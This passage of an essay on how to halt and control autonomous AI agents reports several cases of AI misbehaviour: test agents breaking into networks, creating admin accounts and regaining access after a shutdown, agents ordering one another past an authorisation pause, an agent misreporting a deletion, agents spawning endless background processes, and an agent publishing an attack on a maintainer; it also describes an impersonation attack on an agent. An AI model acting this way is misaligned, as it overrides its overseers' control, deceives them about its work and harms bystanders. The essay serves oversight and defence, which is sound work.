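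The halt also applied only to Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents attacking OpenAI's internal networks from 13 to 19 July. A victim can protect itself but has to rely on someone else to end the program.

It took a week from the day Hugging Face cut the agents off to trace them to OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried that the break-in might have affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. A shared contact point for such clues might have led to OpenAI sooner, although OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed the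 server name.

Good records made the match possible, but they were hard to analyse. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events, and the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and recommends that other defenders have one ready, which they could name in their stop plans.

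OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Its staff knew that the agents were using a message board, but the company misjudged whether the evidence justified a stop. The restart on 7 July had a similar weakness. An internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not grasp the significance of those findings. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the agents had a new message board within about a day.

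OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It also plans to specify who may approve a restart. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the behaviour more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring with hindsight, so this is weaker evidence than a trial on a new kind of incident.

Confirming that the agents had stopped took longer than stopping them. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another copy still running with little traffic. Agents running a different model had also regained administrator access on 19 July, using secrets that the earlier agents left behind.

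The chain also included organisations that nobody had listed. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident. One account belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, who had left an application open to the internet. Modal's own platform was not breached, so the customer had to secure the application. A stop plan can't name such parties in advance, but it can make someone responsible for finding and warning them.

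### Who gives the order

The agents in the July incident also gave one another orders. METR found that they used words such as HOLD and STOP to coordinate, and OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that another had ignored its requests to pause. In another case, an agent paused because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. A different agent then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline. None of these messages proved that the sender had the right to give orders.

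The same weakness appears when the sender is human. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in February by letting twenty AI researchers interact with a group of agents for two weeks and try to break them. Each agent ran on OpenClaw in its own isolated virtual machine and had email, file storage, the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus and others Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The study presents eleven cases of failure. It was designed to show that such failures happen, so it can't show how often they do.

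One of these researchers was the stranger who took over an agent by copying its owner's display name. His first attempt, in a channel where they had already been talking, failed because the agent detected that his permanent user number hadn't changed. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange and judged him by his name and tone. It obeyed his orders to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

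Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user number into the agent's instructions. That would help on Discord, but it is harder to do for an agent that works across many services. It also leaves the decision to the model, which receives instructions and ordinary data in the same stream of text. Shapira and colleagues regard the resulting risk of planted instructions as a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug.

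A stop command therefore has to be authenticated outside the agent. The owner logs in to a separate control program, which checks the owner's identity and right to stop the agent, then ends or freezes the agent's program. The model has no part in the decision, so it can't block a genuine order, and a stranger can't stop the agent by sending the model a false one.

But strict checks can lock out the real owner. In another of the study's tests, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to warn that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him, but they checked his claim by asking the account that was supposedly stolen. An owner whose account really had been stolen would have got the same refusal. A stop plan needs a second route, such as a telephone call to the deployer with a code agreed in advance.

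The checks can also be stricter for some commands than for others. A mistaken pause usually causes some delay, while a mistaken deletion or change of owner may be permanent. A company could let any of ten people pause an agent but require two senior people to restart it, delete its files or transfer control. The impostor in the Discord case gained all these powers at once.

The control program should also report whether the halt worked, because the agent's own report may be wrong. One agent in the study said it had deleted a secret email when it had only disabled its access to the mailbox. The agent's owner could still see the email on the provider's website. In a separate test, the same agent said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it.

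Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, not of the agent. They don't settle who should bear it. When an agent reveals private emails to a stranger, for instance, they ask whether responsibility lies with the person who requested the emails or with whoever created the agent without enough safeguards. Authenticating commands would at least create a record of who gave an order and who authorised that person to give it.

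### Agents whose owner is unknown or gone

All of this assumes that someone can find the owner. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected code from an agent with the account name MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

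The agent's operator later contacted him anonymously and described it as a social experiment. By the operator's account, it ran on OpenClaw with little supervision, and nobody had told it to write the post. It also switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything it was doing. The operator left it running for six days after the post appeared. Since the operator never gave a name, outsiders couldn't check most of this.

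Shambaugh could reject the agent's code but could not stop it from running. The sites it used could remove its post or suspend its accounts. The model companies could refuse its requests, but only if someone told them which requests to look for. Until the operator wrote to him, Shambaugh didn't know whom to ask to shut it down.

Other agents may have no owner left, because the employee who set one up changed jobs, the vendor went bankrupt, or the user forgot about it. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to check for work, whether or not anyone still wants the results. In Shapira and colleagues' study, some agents turned brief requests into background processes with no condition for ending them, then reported success.

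An abandoned agent on a rented server may run until the bill goes unpaid, and one on an office computer may run until someone replaces the machine. Whoever discovers it can treat it like an attack from an unknown source by blocking it, saving the evidence and reporting it to the company that hosts it. The host needs a rule for such reports, for example to write to the last known contact, freeze the agent if nobody replies within a week, and keep a copy for a few months in case an owner appears.

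### Identifiers, registration and permissions that lapse

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each running copy of an AI system have an identifier linked to information about it, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. An identifier would have saved four minutes in the drill, and it could have given Shambaugh an address to write to.

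The main objection is privacy. If an agent shows the same identifier to a clinic, a bank and a political group, they could combine their records and learn a great deal about its user. Using a different identifier for each site would make this harder. The identifier also doesn't have to reveal the owner's name, because the company that issued it could pass on urgent messages. But that company would know which identifiers belong to the same agent, which would make it a target for thieves and governments.

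The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a registration system for autonomous agents. A register could require every agent to have a responsible person or firm, and an emergency contact, before it starts work, much as a company must register before it trades. This would deal with the matplotlib problem more directly than an identifier that the operator can choose not to use. Registration would also burden hobbyists, so a sensible register might cover only agents that spend money, enter contracts or contact strangers.

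Evasion is a more serious objection to both ideas. Ramil and colleagues designed their identity system on the assumption that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost. An agent that loses its registration could then return under a new name the same day. A deposit or an identity check would make each new name harder to get, but an attacker could pass the check with a stolen identity. OpenAI's agents used other people's leaked credentials, so an identifier tied to those accounts would have pointed to the victims.

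Identifiers are therefore more useful for finding the owners of faulty agents than for catching agents that someone wants to hide. As the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity showed, even honest operators have a reason to hide their agents, because sites can block the ones they can identify.

Permissions that expire unless a person renews them cut off an agent's access even when nobody can find its owner. If a permission lasts 30 days and the owner disappears at a random moment in that period, the agent keeps its access for 15 days on average and 30 at most. Weekly renewal cuts the average to three and a half days, but the owner must then renew 52 times a year instead of about 12. People who get that many requests are likely to approve them without looking.

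A person has to renew the agent's permission through a login the agent can't use, or the agent could renew it itself. The permission can expire at a bad time, such as when the only person who can renew a hospital's agent is on holiday. Warnings and a second authorised person reduce that risk. The service can also block new tasks first and give the agent a short time to finish or hand back the ones it has started.

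Lapsing permissions raise fewer privacy concerns than a register, since a service only has to know that its own account holder is still there. They are also harder to evade where a service checks them, because the agent has to get past that check, whereas it could evade a register by not identifying itself. But they don't stop the agent's program from running. An abandoned agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer would lose its email and bank access but could still post on any site that accepts anonymous visitors.
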